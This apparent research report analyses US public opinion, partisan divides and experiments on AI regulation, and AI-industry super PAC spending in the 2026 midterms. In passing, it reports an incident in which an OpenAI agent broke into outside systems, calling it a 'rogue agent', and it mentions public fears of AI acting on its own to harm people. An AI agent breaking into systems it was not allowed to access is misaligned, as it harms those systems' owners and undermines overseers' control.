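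Majorities that large must include most Republicans. Suppose Republicans were 30 percent of the sample and accounted for all of the 9 percent who did not call guardrails important. The share of Republicans who did not want them would then be:

9 ÷ 30 = 30%

At least 70 percent of Republicans would still have wanted guardrails. For independent standards, the same calculation gives at least 53 percent.

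Polls with party breakdowns also find majorities in both parties for regulating AI. In April 2025 political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked a national sample whether the government should strictly regulate AI, and 66 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans agreed (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*). Party made no significant difference once they controlled for ideology, age, education and other traits. But ideology and party overlap so much that controlling for ideology hides part of the effect of party. The raw 12-point gap is a better guide to how far apart the parties' voters were.

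In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,330 citizens in February and March 2026, and 65 percent, including majorities of both parties, said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a mid-September survey of likely voters, large majorities of both parties chose safety over innovation as their top priority for AI.

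Voters divide more by party over how fast AI should develop. In late September, a poll by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC found that 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans held this view. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with little difference between the parties. Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to the environment, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

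The parties also differ on data centers, international cooperation and trust in US regulation of AI. In a September poll by the *New York Times* and Siena College, three-quarters of Democrats but just under half of Republicans opposed building data centers for AI (cited in Stan, 2026, *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*). Fox News (2026) found in May that six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans preferred to act alone. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey quoted by The Washington Times (2026), Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust the country to regulate AI well, probably largely because of who was president.

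| Opinion | Date and sample | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety is the top priority in AI | 15–16 September 2026, 1,007 likely voters | 80% | 73% | 7 | *Trump and AI* |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 2025, adults | 88% | 79% | 9 | Gallup |
| Government should strictly regulate AI | April 2025, adults | 66% | 54% | 12 | Eichen and colleagues |
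| Trust the US to regulate AI well | 2025, adults, including independents who lean to a party | 36% | 54% | 18 | The Washington Times |
| Coordinate with other countries | 15–18 May 2026, voters | about 60% | about 40% | about 20 | Fox News |
| AI is developing too quickly | 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 adults | 76% | 54% | 22 | Labow |
| Oppose building data centers for AI | September 2026, 1,503 likely voters | 75% | 47% | 28 | Stan |

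The smallest gaps may be partly due to chance. If *Trump and AI* surveyed about 350 people from each party, sampling error alone could produce a gap of about 7 points. The gaps of 20 points or more are too large to be explained by sampling error alone.

### Views of AI companies and of the parties

Voters' opinions of AI companies have become more partisan. The Axios Harris Poll ranks 100 well-known companies by reputation. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, but 12 points higher in May 2026. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok also grew in the same direction. Anthropic, which the poll first included in 2026, had a gap of 1 point.

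Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products a few months earlier, while other technology companies had openly allied themselves with the administration. Voters may therefore be judging the companies by which political side they appear to be on. Without an earlier score for Anthropic, the poll cannot show that the dispute changed opinions of the company. Some of the coverage overstated the divide. The Washington Times wrote that Democrats had "almost no favorable view" of such companies, but in the same poll 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 44 percent of Republicans.

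Neither party has a clear advantage with voters on AI. The *Times*/Siena poll found that 42 percent of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40 percent trusted Democrats more, a difference within the margin of error. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that Democrats led on every other issue in the poll, including the economy and immigration. In April, a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,001 registered voters had found 51 percent for Democrats and 46 percent for Republicans on AI, also too close to count as a lead.

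An AP-NORC poll let people answer that they trusted neither party on AI, and 39 percent did. Only 23 percent chose the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans. Even among people who identify with a party, only about half thought their own side would handle AI better. Many voters who pick a party in other polls may do so only because the question leads them to choose one.

### Changes over time

Comparing different polls can suggest trends that never happened. In April 2025, for example, 56 percent of the Massachusetts sample worried that AI "will threaten" the future of humanity. In September 2026, 73 percent of Quinnipiac's sample were concerned that future systems "could potentially threaten" human survival. Concern may well have risen, but the wording could also explain some of the gap, because it is easier to agree that something could happen than that it will.

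Quinnipiac has asked three times, in the same form, whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55 percent said more harm, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

| Quinnipiac poll | AI will do more harm than good |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% |
| March 2026 | 55% |
| September 2026 | 53% |

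The increase came before OpenAI's agent broke into outside systems in July and before AI company employees issued their warnings in September. Those events hardly affected the answers, perhaps because a rogue agent seems remote from daily life. Opposition to a data center in people's own community, however, grew from 65 to 72 percent between the last two polls (Claims Journal (2026), *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds*). Gallup found that 27 percent of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up 7 points from a year earlier (Saad (2026), *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*).

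All of these trends are for the public as a whole. They don't show that polarisation among voters stayed the same, because the total can hold steady while the two parties move in opposite directions.

### Republican opinion around the "hoax" posts

Trump called the alarm about AI a hoax on 14 September 2026, and five days later he called the campaign against data centers a hoax too. If Republican voters had quickly adopted this view, they should have been much less worried by the end of the month. The polls closest to those dates used different questions, so they allow only a rough check.

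The *Times*/Siena poll came out on the morning after the first post, and most of its interviews must have taken place earlier. The *Trump and AI* survey began the same day, and 73 percent of the Republicans in it put safety first. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published the day before the second post, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow development but not stop it. In AP-NORC's interviews of 24 to 28 September, more than half of Republicans still thought AI was developing too quickly.

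Republican voters evidently did not drop their concerns within two weeks. The polls could have missed a smaller change, since no two used the same question. Voters across the parties were also still critical in early October, after the White House and the companies announced their voluntary safety accord. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), most voters said that neither the administration nor Congress took the risks of AI seriously enough, and wanted new regulations.

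Many Republicans had no firm opinion of Trump's AI policy. In *Trump and AI*, 40 percent of them approved of it, 18 percent disapproved and 42 percent were not sure. Among all likely voters, 19 percent approved and 52 percent disapproved. Less than two weeks later, AP-NORC found 31 percent approving and 67 percent disapproving. Both figures were higher because almost nobody in the AP-NORC poll was undecided, which probably reflects how the pollsters handled unsure respondents more than a change in opinion.

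### Beliefs about AI and the economy

Voters who agree on safety rules may still disagree about how AI will affect jobs and prices. For *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (*Public Opinion Quarterly*, 2026), Borwein, Magistro and colleagues asked roughly 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada whether AI would raise or lower prices, improve products, and assist workers or replace them (Dolan, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, 2026).

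The researchers then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people who answer many questions in a similar way. It sorts people by their beliefs, without using their age, income or party. The researchers found four groups, including one that expected AI to help workers and make products cheaper and better, and another that expected companies to replace staff and harm consumers.

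These beliefs predicted which policies people wanted. Those who saw AI as a threat favored measures to delay or stop job losses, such as heavy regulation or bans on some systems. Optimists preferred retraining and help for workers who change industries. Membership in these groups also correlated with existing political preferences, and Borwein and colleagues concluded that ambitious politicians could easily exploit the divisions.

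This seems to contradict Eichen and colleagues, who found that Democrats and Republicans were "of one mind" on regulating AI. The findings probably differ because the two studies asked about different things. Questions about replacing workers revive old arguments over business and welfare, while a general question about regulating AI does not. The *Public Opinion Quarterly* survey covered economic effects at one point in time, so it does not show that voters are dividing over catastrophic risk. But if politicians start presenting AI safety as part of the argument about jobs, party divisions over the economy could spread to it.

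### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

The parties can also move closer together. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed elected officials from counties, cities and townships before and after the release of ChatGPT, with 524 respondents in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. The table shows how many agreed that the government should regulate AI.

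| Officials | 2022 | 2023 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 74% | 18 |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% | 9 |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% | 25 |
| Party gap in points | 32 | 16 | −16 |

The gap between Democratic and Republican officials halved in a year. In 2022 it had been close to the 29-point gap that Jacobson and colleagues found among state legislators a few months earlier. Part of the narrowing was almost inevitable, because Democrats started at 75 percent and had less room to rise. But support for regulation among Republican officials rose from a minority to a majority, at a time when neither party had settled on a position.

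The share of officials expecting AI to have a negative overall effect by 2100 also rose, from 35 to 55 percent. Democrats and Republicans mostly expected similar effects, but Democrats were more supportive of most policies, including rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair. Across the two surveys, 72 percent of respondents supported such rules.

Hatz and colleagues could not rule out causes other than ChatGPT, and these opinions predate Trump's second term. The opinions may also have been loosely held, since 52 percent of the officials did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI. The surveys are best read as evidence that a new technology can bring the parties together before their leaders choose sides.

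### Where AI ranks among the public's priorities

Gallup regularly asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words and can name more than one problem. Gallup (2026) surveyed 1,200 adults by telephone in July, with a margin of error of 4 points. The category closest to AI is "Advancement of computers/technology". The table uses Gallup (2026) for January to July and Gallup's *Most Important Problem* for later figures.

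| Problem named, 2026 | January | February | April | July | August | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government or poor leadership | 32% | 29% | 28% | 28% | 25% | 30% |
| Cost of living | 11% | 8% | 11% | 11% | 16% | 13% |
| Immigration | 10% | 20% | 11% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| War in the Middle East | 1% | under 0.5% | 8% | 3% | 5% | 7% |
| Healthcare | 5% | 4% | 3% | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Computers and technology | under 0.5% | under 0.5% | 1% | under 0.5% | 1% | 1% |

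Mentions of technology never rose above 1 percent. In a sample of 1,200, "under 0.5 percent" means at most 5 people and "1 percent" can mean as few as 6, so the apparent rise after July could come from one person's answer. Mentions of the war, by contrast, rose from almost nothing in February to 8 percent in April. The summer's AI incidents had no comparable effect. Gallup began its September interviews on September 1, before the employees' warnings, so the figures could miss any effect of those warnings.

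The count probably leaves out some concern about AI. A person who expects to lose a job to AI might say "unemployment", and someone angry about Trump's AI policy might say "poor leadership". Open questions also favor issues already on people's minds. Only 3 percent named healthcare in September, but when Gallup asked voters how much each of several issues mattered to them, healthcare was one of the top three, with the economy and the Iran war (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). More people could likewise call AI important if a survey listed it.

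Even on a list of issues, AI ranked low in early 2026. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* placed it 29th of 39 in importance to voters. AI had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue, but an issue near the bottom has more room to rise. Blue Rose also tests how well political videos win support for Democrats, but that gives it no obvious reason to rank AI so low.

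### Why broad support moves few legislators

A hypothetical district shows how little a popular policy can matter in an election. Suppose it has 200,000 voters and a representative who opposes AI safety rules:

- voters who want guardrails: 91% × 200,000 = 182,000
- voters who consider technology a top problem: 1% × 200,000 = 2,000
- of those, voters who do not already support the other candidate: about 1,000

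If all 1,000 switched sides, the representative's margin would shrink by 2,000 votes, or one percentage point, which would matter only in a very close race. Congressional staff seem to make a similar judgment. In Punchbowl News' April survey of senior aides, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6 percent expected AI or data centers to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterms, while 93 percent named inflation. The AI figure was nearly the same among aides from both parties.

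Vague questions are another reason. Quinnipiac's respondents could take "guardrails" to mean anything from a company's own safety plan to a federal licence. A senator could agree with the 91 percent and still vote against every bill before Congress, and Trump could present the voluntary accord as the guardrails people had asked for. In the same poll, 77 percent wanted companies to slow or stop developing powerful AI, but only 30 percent wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety.

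Answers to more precise questions suggest that voters want more than that. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* asked voters to choose between pairs of policies. They preferred required safety reviews to voluntary ones by 65 to 22 percent, government-led standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24 percent, and mandatory standards to no regulation by 78 to 8 percent. But the institute campaigns for AI safety rules, and its "no regulation" option placed all responsibility on users, a position few people would defend.

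Some polls have asked people to choose between competing AI priorities. In December 2025, 80 percent of voters told Fox News they favored careful development, while 20 percent preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries such as China (Balara (2025)). In March 2026, Blue Rose asked whether government should put displaced workers or American competitiveness first. Respondents chose workers by 58 to 20 percent overall, and Trump voters did so by 50 to 24 percent. The wording favored workers, because the competitiveness option mentioned companies profiting "while eliminating jobs in the US". Quinnipiac found 69 percent agreeing that it was important to stay ahead of China, but Claims Journal pointed out that it is unclear how respondents would rank this against safety.

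Respondents can make these choices, such as supporting slower development, without paying more for a product, losing a local data center's tax revenue or watching Congress postpone a healthcare bill. The questions also leave out the details that divided Congress, such as preemption and who should run the tests. When Fox News asked who should regulate AI, Balara found little agreement. The public's consensus therefore does almost nothing to help negotiators resolve the disputes that stopped them in September 2026.

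### Voters and politicians compared

The partisan divide over AI is much wider in Congress than among the public. NOTUS labelled most Republicans in its database positive about AI and most Democrats critical. Among the public, Navigator Research found that favorable views of AI exceeded unfavorable ones by 17 points for Republicans and 2 points for Democrats, a smaller partisan divide than on most issues. The comparison is rough because NOTUS judged politicians by their record, while Navigator asked people how they felt.

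Republican voters differ from their leaders on specific questions too. Johnson and Trump argued in September that slowing AI down would help China, yet a majority of Republicans thought it was developing too quickly. Democratic voters are also divided. A Fox News poll in April found that 61 percent of Democrats and 64 percent of independents viewed AI unfavorably, which makes it hard to describe dislike of AI as a Democratic position.

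Elite polarisation can still spread to voters through party cues, and the growing party gap over OpenAI may be an early example. In mid-September, 42 percent of Republicans were unsure what they thought of Trump's AI policy, so many had yet to decide whether to follow him.

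## Experiments: party cues, framing and whether one AI worry displaces another

Surveys record what people think about AI but not why. In an experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different texts and compare their answers, so any difference larger than chance comes from the texts. This method can test whether fear of human extinction makes people care less about AI's present harms, and how far a party label or a change of emphasis alters support for AI rules.

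### Does extinction risk distract from present harms?

In May 2023 leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Soon afterwards a *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Such critics argue that speculation about future systems leaves less attention for biased decisions, deepfakes and misinformation. If they are right, AI safety competes for attention with other AI policy as well as wars and inflation.

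*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines and opening lines about catastrophic risks, another read about immediate harms, and another about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

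Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed these ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after adjustment for the large number of tests.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
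|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28* | — | +0.25* |
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1–10 | — | — | +0.31 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | — | +0.12 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | 1–10 | — | — | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | — | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | — | −0.42 | +0.11 |

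Only one of the seven results for immediate harms is negative, the sign we would expect if catastrophe headlines distracted people from those harms. That result, −0.42, narrowly missed significance after the adjustment, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. A simple average of the two impact results is about −0.16 on a ten-point scale, so any real loss of concern was probably small. Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

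Hoes says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

What people did in 2023, when warnings about extinction first became prominent, provides a rough check outside a survey. Biden's order that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models. The Ford Foundation also gave more money to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI:

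- 2021 grant: $570,000 ÷ 5 years = $114,000 a year
- August 2023 grant: $1,330,000 ÷ 3 years ≈ $443,000 a year

In a simple statistical model of Google searches that controlled for general interest in AI, searches for ten of 14 topics, advocates and organisations connected with present harms had no clear link to interest in existential risk. Searches for two of the others rose with that interest, while searches for copyright and AI ethics fell as it rose. Almost everything to do with AI was growing at the time, so present harms might have gained still more money and attention without the warnings about existential risk.

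Neither the experiments nor the events of 2023 settle whether attention to one AI risk takes lawmakers' time away from others. A participant can rate every danger 9 out of 10, and a foundation can enlarge its budget, but a committee with room for four AI hearings has to leave some subjects out. The AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023 also had limited room. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, which left one for democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers had said beforehand that existing international and national processes were better suited to such present harms.

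The reverse effect, in which present harms draw attention away from catastrophic risks, may matter more for AI safety. Bills on chatbots and data centers, for example, could take state legislators' time from frontier models. Hoes and Gilardi tested only whether headlines about catastrophe reduce concern about present harms.

### Party labels on AI

The polls taken around Trump's "hoax" posts could not isolate the posts' effect on Republican voters. A party-cue experiment could do so by asking three randomly assigned groups whether the government should test AI models before release. One group would first learn that Trump supports the policy, another that he opposes it, and the third nothing about his view. The differences in support between the groups would measure the cue's effect.

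Such experiments on AI safety policy are scarce, and the nearest substitutes each lack part of the design. For its *National Tracking Poll* (2026), ARI, which campaigns for AI safety rules, asked 750 Republican voters in May about a plan to test advanced AI for national security risks before release. The question said Trump was considering the plan, and about 76 percent supported it. Because everyone was told this, the poll can't show how much of the support was due to him. Even if ARI had removed Trump's name for half the sample, chance alone could have produced a gap of about 6 points between the two halves.

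The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* compares reactions to strong statements by Pope Leo XIV, Senator Hawley and the AI investor Marc Andreessen. Voters agreed more with the pope and Hawley than with Andreessen. But the statements differed in content as well as author, so voters may have preferred what the pope and Hawley said, regardless of who said it.

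*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) randomly assigned participants to read about deceptive uses of AI by either Democratic or Republican candidates. Participants then said whether AI regulation should focus on safety or innovation and whether they wanted an immediate halt to powerful AI. Among the 1,477 who generally favored the Republican Party, 41 percent wanted a halt. The researchers designed the experiment to test whether people excuse misconduct by their own side, not whether they would follow their party's position on an AI bill.

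Party labels can also affect trust in AI systems. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party made the chatbot 28 percent less persuasive. Safety warnings from AI companies could become less persuasive for a similar reason, since voters have begun to judge some of those companies along party lines.

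### Evidence from trade and vaccines

Researchers have run fuller party-cue experiments on other issues. In *Uncertain Signals*, Ma and Miles (2025) randomly varied the parties' positions on an invented US trade agreement. Support fell significantly when participants learned that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party supported it. Learning that their own party supported it made little difference.

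If party cues work the same way for AI, opposition from Republican leaders could reduce Republican support for a safety bill by more than a Republican sponsor would increase it, and prominent Democratic backing alone could also reduce it. But the effect depends on the issue. In a follow-up experiment, Ma and Miles found that equivalent cues had no significant effect on opinions of tax and youth employment policies. They think negative cues about trade make people anxious about who will lose economically. A rule on testing frontier models might not cause that anxiety, unless opponents convinced voters that it would threaten jobs or raise prices.

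*Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026) reports an experiment in which American adults read about a new vaccine, and some also read false claims about its dangers. The false claims raised Democrats' and Republicans' fears by similar amounts. A correction from party leaders reduced those fears only when the leaders were from the reader's own party. By analogy, Hawley or Tillis would have a better chance than any Democrat of persuading Republicans that the alarm about AI was not a hoax.

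These results may not carry over to AI. Vaccines had divided the parties for years before that experiment, whereas *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) found that political ideology predicted views of climate science much better than views of AI. Party cues may have less effect on views of AI because party loyalties on the issue are weaker, but people without a settled opinion may be easier to sway.

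A favorable cue would also have to overcome many Republican voters' existing views of AI's economic effects. In the November 2023 survey by Borwein and colleagues, Americans who saw AI as an economic threat were more likely than the optimists to have voted for Trump in 2020. Participants in the trade experiment, by contrast, could not have had an earlier opinion of the agreement, because it did not exist.

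Party cues also weaken when people have other information. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and McKay, 2026) tested two explanations for why party influence varies so much. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), people who received clear information about a policy relied less on party cues, but encouraging people to think harder had no measurable effect. In three experiments in Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, endorsements lost influence when participants also learned that lobbyists or donors had shaped the party's position. Reports that technology executives lobbied Trump before he cancelled the May 2026 signing contain this kind of information.

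### Changing the emphasis

Framing experiments change which aspect of AI people think about, without mentioning a party. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans either no text, a text on how AI saves energy, or one on how much energy it uses. The table shows the effects on scales from −100 to 100.

| Opinion | Positive text | Negative text |
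|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI will benefit humanity | +1.8 | −10.5 |
| Support for environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

The negative text changed beliefs about the environment more than five times as much as it changed support for regulation. The regulation result is also fragile, because its published p-value of 0.027 comes from a one-sided test. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.054, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold. Whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference, though neither represented a party.

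People who read about AI's energy use became more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, so one worry seems to have spread to others instead of displacing them.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested frames about jobs. In October and early November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an invented politician's statement about AI and automation, while a control group read none. In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. A pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and a balanced one by 4.0, while an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. They found no significant differences by political ideology or country.

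Battiston and colleagues also asked participants whether they would sign one of three real petitions. The optimistic statement reduced willingness to sign by 3 points and the balanced one by 3.5, but the pessimistic statement had no significant effect. The researchers conclude that politicising AI demobilises people, which may explain why parties had avoided the subject. The results support this for optimistic and balanced messages, but they give politicians less reason to avoid warning about AI. The researchers also report less polarisation, by which they mean fewer signatures for the two extreme petitions relative to the balanced one, not a smaller gap between parties.

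Competition with China has been a surprisingly weak frame. In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, an early survey experiment, Americans read one of three short news articles. The one urging heavy investment to stay ahead of China barely changed their views. The other two warned that an AI arms race could lead to catastrophic war. Agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI fell by 27 percent among people who read one of these, but the other had no clear effect. Since the two warnings were much the same, the difference may be due to the wording, the person quoted or chance.

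In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about different AI risks on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers, who work for organisations that want more public pressure for AI rules, argue that concern about everyday harms can create demand for broader safety measures. State laws in 2026 give some reason to doubt this, since worry about children and chatbots mostly produced laws about chatbots.

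People do show a preference for safety when researchers vary the policy instead of the message. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment, in which people judge packages of rules whose features vary at random. In all seven countries studied, people preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation.

Two related trials registered in 2026 have no results yet. Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, tests whether people judge AI differently after reflecting on their economic or their cultural identity. Participants must divide $100 among four organisations, so giving more to one leaves less for the others. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026) tests whether videos and information about AI change support for regulation and redistribution.

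### Time, rival messages and officials

Most of these experiments measure opinions minutes after a single message. Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found that the statements no longer had any detectable effect on policy preferences. But a party leader can repeat a cue for months, so the effect of one text may not predict the effect of a campaign.

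Participants also seldom hear from the other side. *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (Skytte, 2025) found that cues in real news reports barely changed most people's policy views, although earlier experiments with artificial texts often found strong effects. Real reports usually include more information about the policy, which may reduce the cue's influence.

A University of Maryland consultation presented participants with arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, including the objection that a ban could give enemies an advantage. Afterwards, 75 percent of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats supported the treaty. Members of both parties can evidently still agree after hearing counterarguments, but the consultation did not show whether they would still agree if party leaders took opposite sides.

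Officials rarely take part in such experiments. However, for *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI in late 2021. Some offices received a story, such as one about a man wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition error, while others received expert information or only a description of the think tank. The emails focused on either technological competition or ethics.

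*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment in which each legislator's office received one of several messages about AI. Stories increased engagement by 34 percent compared with a plain description, and expert information increased it by 28 percent. Engagement meant clicking a link or signing up for or attending an online seminar. Legislators responded equally to messages about ethics and competition, whichever party they belonged to. But because each office received only one message, the experiment did not test whether interest in ethics comes at the expense of interest in competition. To test displacement, researchers could invite each office to two briefings at the same time, one on frontier AI safety and one on jobs, and record which one its staff attended.

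## The 2026 midterm elections: campaign money and AI as an issue

During the 2026 campaign, American voters heard messages about AI from both sides for months, a length of exposure that no experiment can reproduce. AI companies and their investors paid for some, and candidates and their allies paid for many more, mostly attacks on data centers. On 3 November Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January 2027. Observers disagree about how much AI affected the result.

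### Leading the Future and Public First

Most of the industry's election money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network of them, started in August 2025. It favors light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, which favors stronger safeguards, started a few months later to counter it.

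| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Known donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic ($20 million, to a related nonprofit), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| View of state AI laws | Federal law should override them | Congress should not freeze them without adequate federal safeguards |
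| Spent on congressional races by June 2026 | $23.5 million | $16.6 million |

The spending figures come from OpenSecrets, which tallies federal filings, and were quoted in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, an NPR report carried by Michigan Public. Totals for money raised are less consistent. In April, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported more than $140 million for Leading the Future, a figure that came from the network itself and included affiliated groups. In June, NPR put Leading the Future's total at more than $75 million. Innovation Council Action, a newer group opposed to regulation, pledged about $100 million more, according to The Next Web (2026).

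Neither network's money is easy to trace. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), published in The Intercept, reported that Anthropic had stipulated that its gift could not be used for election campaigning. Early in the campaign, the forum post *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* noted that nobody had disclosed who was funding Public First's super PACs instead. The Intercept also found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog group says broke disclosure rules (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026).

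Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. This makes sense given the Senate's 60-vote threshold. Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, where each party chooses its candidates. One Democratic primary took $21.3 million of it:

21.3 ÷ 50.7 ≈ 42%

At least two-fifths of the primary money therefore went into Democratic contests. Fox News reported that Leading the Future had pledged $1.5 million to support three Republican House candidates in safe districts in Georgia, Montana and Iowa.

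### The fight over Alex Bores

The expensive primary was for an open House seat in Manhattan, New York's 12th District. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. An early ad against him claimed that such laws would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". The race is the clearest case of a group spending against a candidate because of AI safety legislation.

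By Stan's account, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports nearly $19 million in support from three AI-focused groups. One of the three was probably You Can Push Back, a super PAC set up by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. By either count, Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by a wide margin.

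Bores still lost, finishing a close second in June. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the $8 million Leading the Future spent against Bores did not prevent a supporter of AI rules from winning. Bores argued afterwards that the race had moved AI from a "minor or latent issue" to the forefront of politics. As the losing candidate, he had a motive to say so, but NPR also thought the ads had mainly raised his profile in a crowded field.

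The race cannot show how the money affected the vote. Without it, Bores might have won, or he might have remained a little-known state legislator and finished fourth. The race was also unusual. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune (2026) in late June that it was the only race so far in which both sides of the AI industry had fought each other.

### Races in which the ads were about something else

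In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, a House candidate, before the March primary. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the ad called Gober a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". It did not mention AI explicitly, and the closest reference was a line about investing in technology to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination, but because the ad didn't discuss AI rules, his victory is not evidence of what Texas Republicans think about them.

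Results elsewhere were mixed. AI and cryptocurrency groups "spent big and lost often" in the Illinois Democratic primaries, according to Fortune (2026). In North Carolina, Public First spent $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, who led by just over 1,000 votes with a recount pending (Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026)).

The industry mostly stayed out of the close races in November. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. In the largest such effort, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. By then, Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that AI money in politics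 was clearly not working. In all, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, and Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent.

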